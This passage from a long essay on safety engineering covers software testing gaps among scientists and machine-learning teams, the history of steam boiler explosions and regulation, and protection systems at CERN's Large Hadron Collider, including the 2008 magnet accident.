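These checks catch different mistakes. If the astronomer types the strength of gravity 10% too high, the energy stays constant because the program uses the same wrong number throughout. The limiting case reveals the error, because two stars that should circle each other instead follow an oval and complete each orbit in about 16% less time than they should. But if the astronomer types the third star's mass as 3 instead of 0.3, the program passes both checks and still gives a wrong answer.

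Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies published before January 2013, and 30% of these reported problems with oracles, the means of checking whether a program's output is correct. One common remedy is to write a second program independently and compare the results. When the results differ, however, it is hard to tell which program is wrong, and Brilliant and colleagues found in an experiment that independently written programs can fail in the same way. Hatton and colleagues compared several programs for geoscientists and got results that were all reasonable but essentially different.

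Another remedy is metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. If the astronomer rotates the starting arrangement of the stars by 90 degrees, the final arrangement should also rotate by 90 degrees, and she can check this without knowing the correct final arrangement. In programs that solve partial differential equations, this method has revealed faults that tests on special cases could not. However, someone has to work out which relations between input and output to test. Kanewala and Bieman found no evidence that scientists used the method outside research on testing.

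Testing is harder without an oracle, but scientists can still write a specification. The astronomer can specify that energy must stay constant without knowing the correct answer, and this requirement serves the same purpose as the batch limit at Texas Tech.

Some other obstacles in the review come from habit and training. Many scientists treat a program and the scientific model behind it as one thing, and they run the program to judge the model rather than to look for mistakes in the code. This can lead them to misdiagnose an odd result. Some scientists thought they had to change the physics in their model, and later found that the cause was a small fault in the code.

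### How often scientists test

Only 12 of the 62 studies in the review described using any of five standard kinds of test, and eight of those mentioned just one. Clune and colleagues found that climate modellers ran many system tests but almost no unit tests. When they added unit tests to old code, they found two faults that system testing could not have revealed.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures, from 868 scientists who program, surveyed in the summer of 2025. Of these, 809 worked in higher education and 843 worked in the United States. The largest group was graduate research assistants, with 331 respondents. The team recruited this convenience sample partly through communities for research programmers, so it probably leaves out many casual programmers.

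Among respondents who had heard of unit tests, fewer than half used them regularly, and the same was true of regression tests and system tests. Regular users of each were so an even smaller share of all respondents. Version control, which records every change to the code, was much more common. 65% of respondents knew of it and 41% used it most of the time or always. Only 26% had heard of continuous integration, which automatically builds and checks a program after each change, and about 9% used it more than half the time. 191 respondents, or 22%, did not know any of the practices in the survey.

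More experienced programmers used these practices somewhat more. The correlation between experience and a combined score for all the practices was 0.29, so experience accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Researchers in computer and information services averaged about 2.5 on the score and life scientists about 1.2, and computing researchers still scored higher than researchers in every other field after the team adjusted for experience. Both groups do research, so a difference in curiosity is unlikely to explain the gap. Computing researchers have probably had more training in software, and some of them may write more of it for other people to use.

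Respondents also described how they had checked code written by an AI tool. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 of these accounts. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The 3% may be slightly low, because the study counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a formal set of tests. Respondents' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they reported.

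These surveys show that formal testing is uncommon among scientists. They do not show that it is less common among scientists than in companies, because only 13 of the 868 respondents worked in the private sector.

### Machine-learning teams in laboratories and companies

The most direct comparison comes from machine learning. Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020), in *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, compiled 29 recommended practices and asked 313 practitioners whether their teams followed each one "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely". The largest groups of respondents came from technology companies and research laboratories, and the rest came from other companies and government organisations.

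Technology companies had the highest rate of complete adoption, and research organisations tended to adopt less. Serban and colleagues show this difference in a bar chart, without a statistical test. But six of the 29 practices concern deployment, such as monitoring a model in use or automatically returning to an earlier version when a new one fails. Without these six, adoption rates were "similar".

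That considerably weakens the case against research laboratories, because a team that has released nothing doesn't need a way to withdraw a release. For the practices that apply to both kinds of organisation, including testing and code review, the survey shows little sign of an overall gap, though an average over 23 practices could hide a difference in testing.

Testing was in any case unpopular across the whole sample, companies included. Serban and colleagues ranked the practices from most to least adopted:

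| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the training objective as a measurable number | 1 |
| Share a clearly defined training objective within the team | 2 |
| Continuously measure the model's quality and performance | 4 |
| Have colleagues review training code | 20 |
| Enforce fairness and privacy | 21 |
| Test the code that prepares the model's inputs | 23 |
| Run automated regression tests | 27 |

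The teams did write specifications of a sort, since their two most common practices were defining an objective and quantifying it. But the objective is usually about performance, as customers' specifications mostly are. The practice closest to a requirement about harm, which concerned fairness and privacy, ranked 21st.

Team size complicates the comparison between organisations. Larger teams adopted more practices, and research groups may well be smaller than company teams. Suppose, for illustration, that small teams adopt 40% of the practices and large teams 60%, wherever they work. If 80% of laboratory teams are small but only 40% of company teams are, laboratories will average 44% and companies 52%, a gap of eight percentage points even though the type of organisation has no effect of its own. Serban and colleagues do not break down their results by team size and organisation together,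 so readers cannot tell how much of the real gap is due to team size. If most of it is, a research organisation with large teams should do about as well as a company.

Later work by the same group mostly repeats the finding without retesting it. Serban's slides, *End to end machine learning engineering*, again rank technology companies first and research organisations last. *AutoML adoption in software engineering for machine learning* uses the same survey but finds that laboratories, along with technology companies, were ahead of the other organisations in automating parts of model-building. According to the project page *SE4ML*, the team published an extended study in 2023. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the comparison between laboratories and companies.

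Other evidence suggests that product teams have trouble with testing too. *Initial Insights on MLOps* (2024) reports that companies have been slow, and sometimes sceptical, in adopting MLOps, a set of guidelines for developing and running machine-learning software. Deve (2024), in *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams*, summarises a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which Japanese practitioners rated testing and making decisions with customers as the hardest parts of their work. The practitioners named the missing oracle as one of the main causes, and some said their customers did not understand machine learning and had unrealistic expectations of it.

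These practitioners' customers had needs, but those needs did not determine the correct output for every input. A company predicting which shoppers will return next month, like the astronomer, doesn't know the answer in advance, although it can check a month later. The oracle is missing because of the task, regardless of who asked for the program, and correct behavior is even harder to specify for a general-purpose model. Research probably involves more tasks without an oracle than payroll work does, which would produce some difference in testing even if scientists and product teams were equally careful.

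### Testing a prototype

Serban and colleagues suggest that research teams may know about the recommended practices but build only prototypes, for which partial adoption is enough. Research software engineers, who write software for scientists professionally, make a similar point in *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (Kehrer, Haines and colleagues, 2025), which reports their discussions with academics who study software engineering. The engineers felt that many developers in science would find the full range of formal tests overwhelming and excessive, because so much of their code is a short-lived prototype or demonstration. They thought many of these developers only try a few sample inputs. The working group was small, but its impression fits the survey figures.

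The argument for light testing is sound for code that really is short-lived. Suppose a script has a 20% chance of containing an error that would waste ten hours of each user's time, and tests to catch the error would take 20 hours to write. With one user, the expected loss is two hours, a tenth of the time needed to write the tests. Early requirements also change quickly, so a scientist may have to discard tests within days of writing them.

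The calculation changes if other people start using the script. With ten users, the tests would save as much time as they take, and with 100 users the expected loss is 200 hours. But the author still expects to lose only two hours and would still have to spend 20 to prevent that loss. In the precaution model, the author's share of the harm, λ, has fallen to 1%. Not testing therefore remains sensible for the author, even though it has become a bad decision for everyone else.

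Scientists often reuse research code. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, about 36% of respondents said their own research group reused their code most of the time or always, and 9.5% said scientists outside the group did. Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists often test a program only on the first problem they wrote it for, so its results on a different problem may be unreliable. Serban warns that flaws persist as people copy and modify research code.

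A program can also do harm without anyone reusing it, because people rely on its results. Coding errors have forced researchers to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy. A scientist may run a script once, for one paper, and then delete it, but anyone who uses the paper's findings still depends on the script having worked correctly.

The defence therefore fails when a prototype goes into use and nobody returns to write the specification and the tests. By then the work is usually harder. Clune and colleagues cite the age of scientific code as one obstacle to adding unit tests. The graduate student who knew what a function was supposed to do may also have left. The label "prototype", like "preview" on some AI models, describes what the developers intended but does not limit what users do. Companies can also skip this work, for instance when a demonstration impresses a customer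 who then wants the software delivered next month.

*No Free Lunch* (2024) notes that academia often fails to reward work on software quality and rarely teaches it. The research software engineers in the working group knew that they were building up "technical debt", the extra work that today's shortcuts will cause later, and agreed that research software needed better testing. They described software for particle accelerators and large microscopes as an exception, because it often has firm requirements from the start, determined by the machine. Programmers can test against those requirements even though the research can be as curiosity-driven as any other.

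## High-pressure steam boilers in Britain and the United States

Steam power was developed to meet customers' needs. Mine owners wanted to pump out water, mill owners wanted to turn their machines, and American merchants wanted boats that could go upriver. In 1776 Matthew Boulton, who manufactured James Watt's engines, boasted that he sold what the whole world wanted (Lienhard, 1999, *I Sell Here, Sir, What All The World Desires To Have — Power*). These customers had a clear purpose and money to spend, yet boilers kept exploding for more than a century, which counts against the idea that need leads to early safety engineering.

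Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, introduced this history to software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992). IEEE's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021. Leveson drew on John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), a history of how steamboat explosions led to the first federal safety laws in the United States.

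### Why owners wanted high pressure

Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. They got much of their force from a condenser, which cooled the used steam to leave a vacuum on the far side of the piston. A perfect vacuum adds about 15 pounds, so with steam at 10 pounds, each square inch of piston gets a push of at most 25 pounds. Steam at 100 pounds gives four times that push without a condenser, so a high-pressure engine could produce much more power for its size.

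Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States designed high-pressure engines. These suited the Mississippi and the Ohio especially well. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, explains that a high-pressure engine was light enough for a shallow river, powerful enough for a swift current, and cheap to build. Western steamboats first ran at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch, and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Reserve power also protected the boat, because a vessel that lost headway in a fast current could hit the shore. Engineers therefore had a defensible reason to disable any device that limited the pressure.

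Watt opposed high pressure because he considered the added risk of explosion unacceptable. He also sold the competing engine, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt had misrepresented an explosion in newspapers and private letters. But the danger was real, and in 1803 a high-pressure boiler exploded at Greenwich. According to a history by Richard Hills, quoted in Yodaiken's *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer had stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

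It is less clear that low pressure was safe. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) note in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that up to 1832, low-pressure boilers on American steamboats had injured more people than high-pressure ones. This does not refute Watt, because it is a count rather than a rate.

### How a boiler explodes

A boiler is a closed vessel partly filled with water. In a cylindrical boiler, the steam pulls the shell apart along its length with a stress equal to

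pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the metal

A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. The stress in the iron is the pressure times the boiler's radius, divided by the iron's thickness. At 100 pounds per square inch of pressure, that is 100 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 8,400 pounds per square inch. If corrosion eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles to 16,800, the same as in an uncorroded boiler at twice the pressure. A corroded boiler can therefore burst at a pressure it has held for years.

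When a boiler's shell splits, the hot water causes much of the damage. At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 170°C. Once the pressure drops, the water is far above its new boiling point, and part of it turns into steam almost instantly. Bernhardt compares the energy in a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 pounds per square inch with that in a pound of gunpowder.

Low water can also destroy a boiler. Steamboat boilers contained flues, tubes that carried hot gases through the water, and the surrounding water kept the flues from overheating. The water typically covered the flues by only an inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. If it fell below them, the iron could become red-hot and collapse. This was a particular danger at landings, because stopping the engine also stopped the pump that fed the boiler, while the fire kept burning. Langlois and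 colleagues report that most explosions happened at or near docks.

Scale, the mineral crust that builds up inside a boiler, overheats the iron by keeping water away from it, and also wastes fuel. In June 1886 the magazine POWER reported an estimate that a sixteenth of an inch of scale raised fuel consumption by 15%, and a quarter of an inch by 60%. So even an owner who cared only about the coal bill had a reason to clean the boiler.

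The main protection against excess pressure was the safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high. It is useless if it sticks or somebody holds it down. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, writes that it was not unusual for British workers to put bricks on the valve to get more pressure.

Marten (1872), in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorted 1,046 explosions by their supposed cause:

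| Supposed cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boiler | 145 |
| Excess pressure, including wedged or overweighted safety valves | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes, generally because they were too weak | 119 |
| Low water, scale, or a setting that exposed dry iron to the flame | 114 |
| Lightning, fire or another outside cause | 9 |
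| Uncertain | 397 |

Marten warned that many of these causes were probably wrong. He was also chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers, which gave him a reason to notice faults an inspector could find. Even so, excess pressure accounts for only 137 of the 649 explosions with a stated cause (about 21%). In most of the others, the boiler was too weak to begin with or had weakened in use.

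### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Engineers improved the engine much faster than they came to understand the boiler. Leveson describes how they quickly learned about the action of steam in the cylinder and the strength of engine parts, but knew little about corrosion or the causes of explosions. They added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated, yet explosions became more frequent. The designers had assumed that operators would be careful and competent, but many had little training, and they could get more work out of the engine by overriding the safety devices.

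The usual figure for the American death toll comes from the Commissioner of Patents, who estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. Bernhardt considers this figure slightly too high and cites the economist David Denault's count of 2,221 deaths for roughly the same period. But Langlois and colleagues cite a higher estimate, about 3,270, by the historian Louis Hunter.

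In 1830 a boiler explosion aboard the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed dozens of people. The US Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts and applied science. Historians generally consider this funding the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836, a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested the popular theories about boiler explosions and blew up boilers in a quarry.

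According to one theory, water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. The team found that water did not break down this way. According to another, a boiler would explode only if the pressure rose suddenly, but the team showed that it could explode without a sudden rise. Many people also believed that water injected into a boiler full of hot, dry steam would flash into vapour and burst it. When the team tried this, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they injected more water. The pressure falls because the water takes heat from the steam as it warms up and evaporates.

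If a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure, its owner can do a lot to prevent explosions by building it strongly and keeping it in good condition. The institute published guidelines for designing and constructing boilers, pointed out problems with the taps that crews used to check the water level, and made suggestions about the quality of iron. It also urged Congress to regulate steamboats and to require engineers to meet standards of experience, knowledge and character.

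Thirty years of demand for high-pressure engines had not produced this knowledge, likely in part because an owner who paid for such experiments would also have helped every competitor. Customers did not insist on safety either. Bernhardt describes bored passengers who pressed captains to race other boats.

Public research was slow to reach the people who needed it. The institute published the report in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew about it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. In 1866 an English jury still blamed an explosion in Leicester on gases from decomposed steam, although Marten thought the boiler had burst because a manhole weakened its shell.

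A safety device with scientific backing could also fail in practice. The inventor Cadwallader Evans, apparently working closely with Bache, developed a "safety guard" that used an alloy with a low melting point to warn of overheating. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. According to Bernhardt, it apparently did not work well, and the engineers on board called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

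### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* points out that these laws had little effect because each applied only to travel within one state. Congress took longer to act. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, owners opposed regulation, people disagreed about what caused explosions, and Congress worried about its constitutional power to interfere with private property. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year and a much stronger one in 1852.

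| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Local appointees of federal judges | A new federal Steamboat Inspection Service |
| Who paid them | Owners, at $5 per inspection | The government |
| Boiler inspection | Twice a year, with no stated criteria | Yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times working pressure |
| Other main provisions | Owners liable for damages, with any explosion counting as evidence of negligence | Licences for engineers and pilots, a locked safety valve, adequate feed water, and iron stamped by quality |

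The first Act gave inspectors little reason to be strict, because fees were their only income from the job. Langlois and colleagues add that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test. Victims rarely sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages, so owners bore a smaller share of the harm.

The water-pressure test in the second Act was much more informative. The inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped up the pressure. Because water barely compresses, a shell that fails under cold water leaks or splits without a violent explosion. A boiler that holds 165 pounds in the test has a good margin at a working pressure of 110. Langlois and colleagues give 110 pounds as the legal maximum, while Bernhardt gives 150 and adds that inspectors were satisfied if crews stayed at or below 170. Congress had written a testable specification,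 but people did not always keep to it.

To find out whether the laws worked, Langlois and colleagues combined a corrected list of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. Simple averages of their yearly rates show a long decline:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
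| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1847–51 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The rate of explosions had roughly halved before the first federal law. Langlois and colleagues attribute the long decline partly to small improvements by boilermakers and mechanics, and suggest that changes in ownership helped. The share of boats with a single owner rose from 19% in 1830 to 27% in 1860, and a single owner has more reason to supervise the crew than one of six partners. Market demand therefore probably improved safety, but slowly.

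After allowing for this trend, the researchers found a significant effect for the 1852 Act but not for the 1838 Act. Explosions in 1853 were 77% below the rate projected from the earlier trend, although by 1860 the difference had shrunk to 42%. Some of the improvement may have come from better water gauges and from pumps that could feed a boiler while the boat was docked, both of which spread around the same time. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

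### Why American boilers killed more people

In Britain, recorded deaths from stationary boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, partly because records improved and there were more boilers. In 1817 a parliamentary committee had recommended inspections, pressure tests and two safety valves for steamboat boilers, but the government did not put its advice into effect.

The engineer William Fairbairn and steam users in Manchester founded an association in 1855 to inspect members' boilers for a fee. Fairbairn hoped it would remove "any pretence for Government inspection". At first the association refused to offer insurance because it thought insured owners would become careless. But owners wanted cover, and in 1859 a rival company began combining insurance with inspection. By 1864 the association had to offer its own financial guarantee.

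Boiler insurers had a financial reason to look for corroded plates, because they paid for explosions. But inspection was voluntary, and in 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The owners who chose inspection may also have been more careful than the rest. An insurer could drop a client with a dangerous boiler but could not stop the client from using it.

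Leveson writes that Britain eventually enforced high standards and that explosions then fell dramatically. But according to Bartrip, the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required notice of explosions and allowed official inquiries without requiring inspections, and an 1890 Act only added more types of boiler. Deaths had already fallen before the 1882 Act, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 40 in 1881. Bartrip suggests several possible reasons for this fall, including stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law on employers' liability.

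By 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States. She appears to have taken these figures from Burke, and both fit the earlier records. British deaths were down to 33 in 1885, while Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reported 259 American deaths in 1880. But 1905 was an unusually bad year in the United States. *List of boiler explosions* includes 58 deaths at the Grover shoe factory in Massachusetts and 66 on the warship *Bennington*. If the American total includes both disasters, it falls to 259 without them, still more than 18 times the British figure.

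A fair comparison would divide deaths by the number of boilers, but neither Leveson nor Bartrip gives that number for 1905. The United States had roughly twice as many people as Britain, so the 27-to-1 gap in deaths shrinks to about 14 to 1 per person. Boilers would have been equally dangerous in the two countries only if Americans had about 14 times as many per person, which is hard to believe.

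People in both countries wanted steam for much the same purposes, so the technology's origin can't explain this gap. Institutional differences probably explain part of it. Britain's Factory and Workshop Act of 1901 required owners to have a competent person examine every factory boiler at least once every 14 months, but British deaths had already fallen to 33 in 1885, so compulsory inspection can't be the whole explanation. Insurance alone doesn't explain the gap either. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began combining insurance with inspection in the United States in 1866, yet *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) reports that accidents continued to rise steeply. An inspector had examined the Grover factory's boiler about three months before a hidden defect destroyed it.

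American manufacturers had no common standard for designing boilers. After the Grover disaster and another shoe factory explosion in 1906, a five-member board wrote boiler rules that Massachusetts enacted. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a more widely applicable code, dated 1914, that defined a maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum distance between rows of rivets, and the minimum capacity of pressure-relief valves. Most of the United States and Canada later made it law.

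Thomson reports that the rate of American boiler explosions was effectively zero by about 1970, although modern power stations use steam at about 2,400 pounds per square inch, 16 times the usual nineteenth-century maximum. The code was only one reason for the decline, because engineers also had better steel, reliable welding and new ways to find cracks.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson told this history because she thought software engineers were repeating it. Computer hardware, like the steam engine, had improved faster than the knowledge people needed to use it safely. Engineers were also relying on safety methods that nobody had properly tested, such as running several independently written programs and taking the majority answer, even though Brilliant and colleagues had found that such programs could fail together.

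Leveson's clearest example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers removed the usual hardware safety interlocks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware protection. Leveson recommended simple designs and praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code. A British system had 100,000 lines and violated a long-standing safety principle by combining shutdown with ordinary control.

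The comparison between boilers and software works well for human behavior and incentives. Leveson describes operators who have to confirm data on a screen and, after seeing few errors, start pressing "enter" without checking. A designer who assumes that operators will always check the data, or will never put bricks on a safety valve, will overestimate how safe the system is.

The technical comparison between boilers and software is weaker. Boilers deteriorate, so an annual inspection can find a thin plate before it bursts. Software does not corrode, and a design fault is present in every copy from the start, even if it causes trouble only when conditions change. Holding 165 pounds in a water-pressure test is strong evidence that a boiler will hold 110, because higher pressure always puts more stress on it. Software has no equivalent test, since a program can handle thousands of complicated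 inputs and still fail on a simple one.

Leveson hoped that a stronger scientific foundation would make software safer, as it had with boilers. The history of boilers only partly supports this. Many of the explosions that Marten recorded came from corrosion, poor construction or neglected repairs, and owners could have replaced worn-out plates without any new science. Leveson recognised that knowledge was not enough, noting that bad management had defeated potentially effective safety programmes at Bhopal and in the *Challenger* disaster. Even if software developers understood their programs much better, they would still need a reason to delay a release when they found a fault.

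## The Large Hadron Collider

Steam boilers met an obvious need and kept exploding for more than a century. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by contrast, wanted the Large Hadron Collider so they could learn which particles appear at energies no accelerator had reached, and no customer needed the answer. Yet CERN's engineers began working out how the machine could destroy itself years before they switched it on, and they set numerical limits on how often its protection could fail.

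The collider is a ring 26.7 kilometres around, about 100 metres underground. Two beams of protons circulate in opposite directions and cross at four points, where detectors record what the collisions produce. Roughly 8,000 magnets control the beams (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*). The magnets are superconducting, so current flows through them without resistance, but only while liquid helium keeps them within about two degrees of absolute zero.

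### The energy in the beam

At its design strength, each beam consists of 2,808 bunches of 115 billion protons, and each proton has an energy of 7 tera-electronvolts (TeV). That is only 1.12 × 10^−6 joules, comparable to a mosquito in flight, but the beam has more than 300 trillion protons:

2,808 × 1.15 × 10^11 × 1.12 × 10^−6 J ≈ 362 million J

According to *Introduction to Machine Protection* (2016), one LHC beam stores as much energy as a 200-metre train travelling at 155 kilometres per hour. Earlier accelerators stored about a hundredth as much.

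In the early 2000s, engineers knew little about how much beam it would take to damage equipment, so they fired protons into a stack of metal plates at 0.45 TeV, the energy at which protons enter the ring. Copper reached its damage limit at 2 trillion protons, less than 1% of a full beam. Simulations indicated that the safe number of protons is inversely proportional to the energy raised to the power of 1.7. At 7 TeV the energy is 15.6 times as high, so the limit drops by a factor of about 106, to roughly 19 billion protons, a sixth of a single bunch.

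The magnets store even more energy than the beams, about 10 billion joules altogether. Only 10 millijoules per cubic centimetre can warm a magnet enough to end its superconductivity, an event called a quench. The current then meets resistance and heats the magnet further.

### Getting the beam out in time

*Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016) describes how the engineers classified the failures that could send the beam off course, estimated the probability and consequences of each, worked out how to prevent or mitigate the worst ones, and then repeated the process. Apart from faults in the fast magnets that inject and extract the beam, the fastest failure was a loss of power to non-superconducting magnets near two of the experiments. The beam would drift far enough within ten milliseconds to destroy all the collimators, movable blocks that normally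 absorb stray protons. The engineers thought this failure would probably happen during the collider's lifetime, so they required the protection system to detect it and remove the beam in less than one millisecond.

The first part of that system is a set of more than 3,600 beam-loss monitors around the ring. When stray protons hit something, they produce a shower of particles, which the monitors measure. Electronics take a new reading every 40 microseconds and compare it with a limit that depends on the beam's energy.

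If a reading is too high, a signal goes to the beam interlock, a network that lets the beam circulate only while all its inputs permit it. Wenninger counts 189 inputs, from equipment such as power supplies, vacuum valves and tunnel doors. Signals travel around the ring in both directions, so that one always takes the shorter route. The design is also fail-safe, so unplugging the cable that triggers the beam dump makes the dump fire.

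During a dump, 15 fast magnets push the beam out of the ring, starting in a three-microsecond gap that operators keep free of protons. Another 15 magnets lift it clear, and ten more sweep it across a ten-metre carbon block, the only component that can absorb a full beam. Without the sweep, the beam could drill several metres into the carbon. The dump can take about 270 microseconds, or three trips around the ring, from the request until the last proton leaves.

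Separate detectors monitor for quenches. When one detects a quench, it switches off the power supply and turns on heaters inside the magnet, so that the energy spreads through the magnet instead of burning one spot. Large resistors absorb the energy from the rest of the circuit, and the interlock dumps the beam.

Operators sometimes need to disable an interlock for a test, so the designers defined a "safe beam", too weak to damage copper. Operators may ignore certain interlock signals while running a safe beam, but the interlocks take effect again automatically if the beam becomes stronger. The definition proved too strict for the instruments during early operation, and CERN relaxed it for commissioning.

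### How CERN set its reliability targets

In *Reliability of Beam Loss Monitors System for the Large Hadron Collider*, Guaglio, Dehning and Santoni adapted an industrial standard for electronic safety systems to work out how reliable the monitoring system should be. The standard was meant for protecting people, but they used it to protect magnets. The standard combines the severity of an accident with its expected frequency to give a required level of reliability.

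They estimated that replacing a destroyed magnet would take about 30 days, which counted as "major" severity. Frequency was harder to estimate because no comparable machine existed. Experience with CERN's previous collider suggested more than ten dangerous beam losses a year, and the team hoped for fewer than 1,000 beam dumps, so they assumed 100 dangerous losses. From these inputs, they set a limit of one dangerous failure of the protection system in 10 million hours.

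They also calculated a limit from the stock of spare magnets. With 16 spares of the relevant type and 20 years of operation, CERN could lose 0.8 magnets a year without running out of spares. Dividing that by 4,000 operating hours and 100 dangerous losses gives a limit of two failures per million hours, 20 times as lenient as the standard.

CERN chose the stricter target for the protection system as a whole. In *Reliability Assessment of the LHC Machine Protection System*, Filippini, Dehning and colleagues calculated that a simplified version of the system would meet this target, with about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failing dangerously each year. Meeting it would mean about 41 false dumps a year, which at roughly three hours each would take up around 3% of the physicists' operating time.

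Filippini and Uythoven, in *Update and Summary of the Dependability Assessment*, analysed about 2,100 ways in which components of the beam dump could fail. They then removed one safeguard at a time from their model:

| Version of the beam dump | Chance of a dangerous failure per year | False dumps per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 1 in 4 million | 4.1 |
| No duplicate trigger | 1 in 2,100 | 4.0 |
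| No spare among the fast magnets | 1 in 90 | 3.9 |
| No check that the magnets match the beam's energy | 1 in 17 | 3.4 |
| No system for handling a magnet that fires by itself | 1 in 3 | 4.1 |

These safeguards cost almost nothing in false dumps, so even an impatient physicist would want them.

The calculations came from CERN's own staff and depend on assumed failure rates, but early operation gave them some support. Holzer (2011) reports that the monitors triggered 80 emergency dumps in a year and a half, fewer than the assumed 100 a year. The analysis had also assumed that only one monitor would detect each loss, but in practice several did.

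### The accident of 19 September 2008

CERN sent the first beams around the ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, engineers were testing the magnets with no beam in the machine when a soldered joint between two magnets failed. An electric arc released about 600 megajoules of magnetic energy, more than a full beam contains, and several tonnes of helium escaped.

CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) explains how one bad joint did so much damage. Helium poured into the vacuum space that insulates the magnets, faster than the relief valves could let it out, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports. The damage extended over about 700 metres of tunnel, and CERN had to remove 53 magnets. Nobody was hurt. The collider restarted in November 2009, 14 months after the accident. The engineers' scale for beam failures had classed anything needing more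 than 200 days of repair as "catastrophic".

The arc destroyed the joint, so the exact fault "will always remain speculative", but investigators reproduced similar defects in the laboratory by badly departing from the soldering procedure.

A bad joint is hard to detect because even a tiny resistance can be dangerous at such high currents. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint has a resistance of a ten-millionth of an ohm. At 13,000 amperes, the peak in the main circuits, it produces 17 watts of heat (13,000² × 10^−7) in a place that should produce almost none, but the voltage across it is only about a thousandth of a volt. The existing detectors had evidently not been sensitive enough at the joints and the cables between magnets. After the accident, CERN designed a dedicated system to monitor both for abnormal resistance, using some 2,000 crates of electronics and 160 kilometres of cable.

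The engineers had considered helium leaks but underestimated how bad one could be. The flow in the 2008 leak substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, as Sakharov (2026) points out in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. CERN revised its worst case and planned to enlarge the relief openings 40-fold, enough for twice that flow. It also strengthened the anchors of some magnets.

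Reliability calculations can cover thousands of failure modes and still omit the first one to occur, as happened here. The impressive figures gave the probability that the protection system would fail to remove a dangerous beam, but the accident on 19 September happened with no beam in the machine.

CERN then found that the problem went beyond one joint. Sensitive tests in other sectors, reported in December 2008, had revealed no further abnormal resistance in joints made in the tunnel, but during the repairs engineers found a soldering problem in roughly 15% of all the high-current joints. They could not fix it immediately, so CERN limited the beams to 3.5 TeV, half the design energy, in 2010 and 2011. It allowed 4 TeV in 2012, after a period in which no magnet had quenched with beam in the machine, and repaired the joints in 2013 and 2014 before going to 6.5 TeV. The physicists therefore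 ran the collider well below its design energy for several years because of a known hazard.

### Could a collision destroy the Earth?

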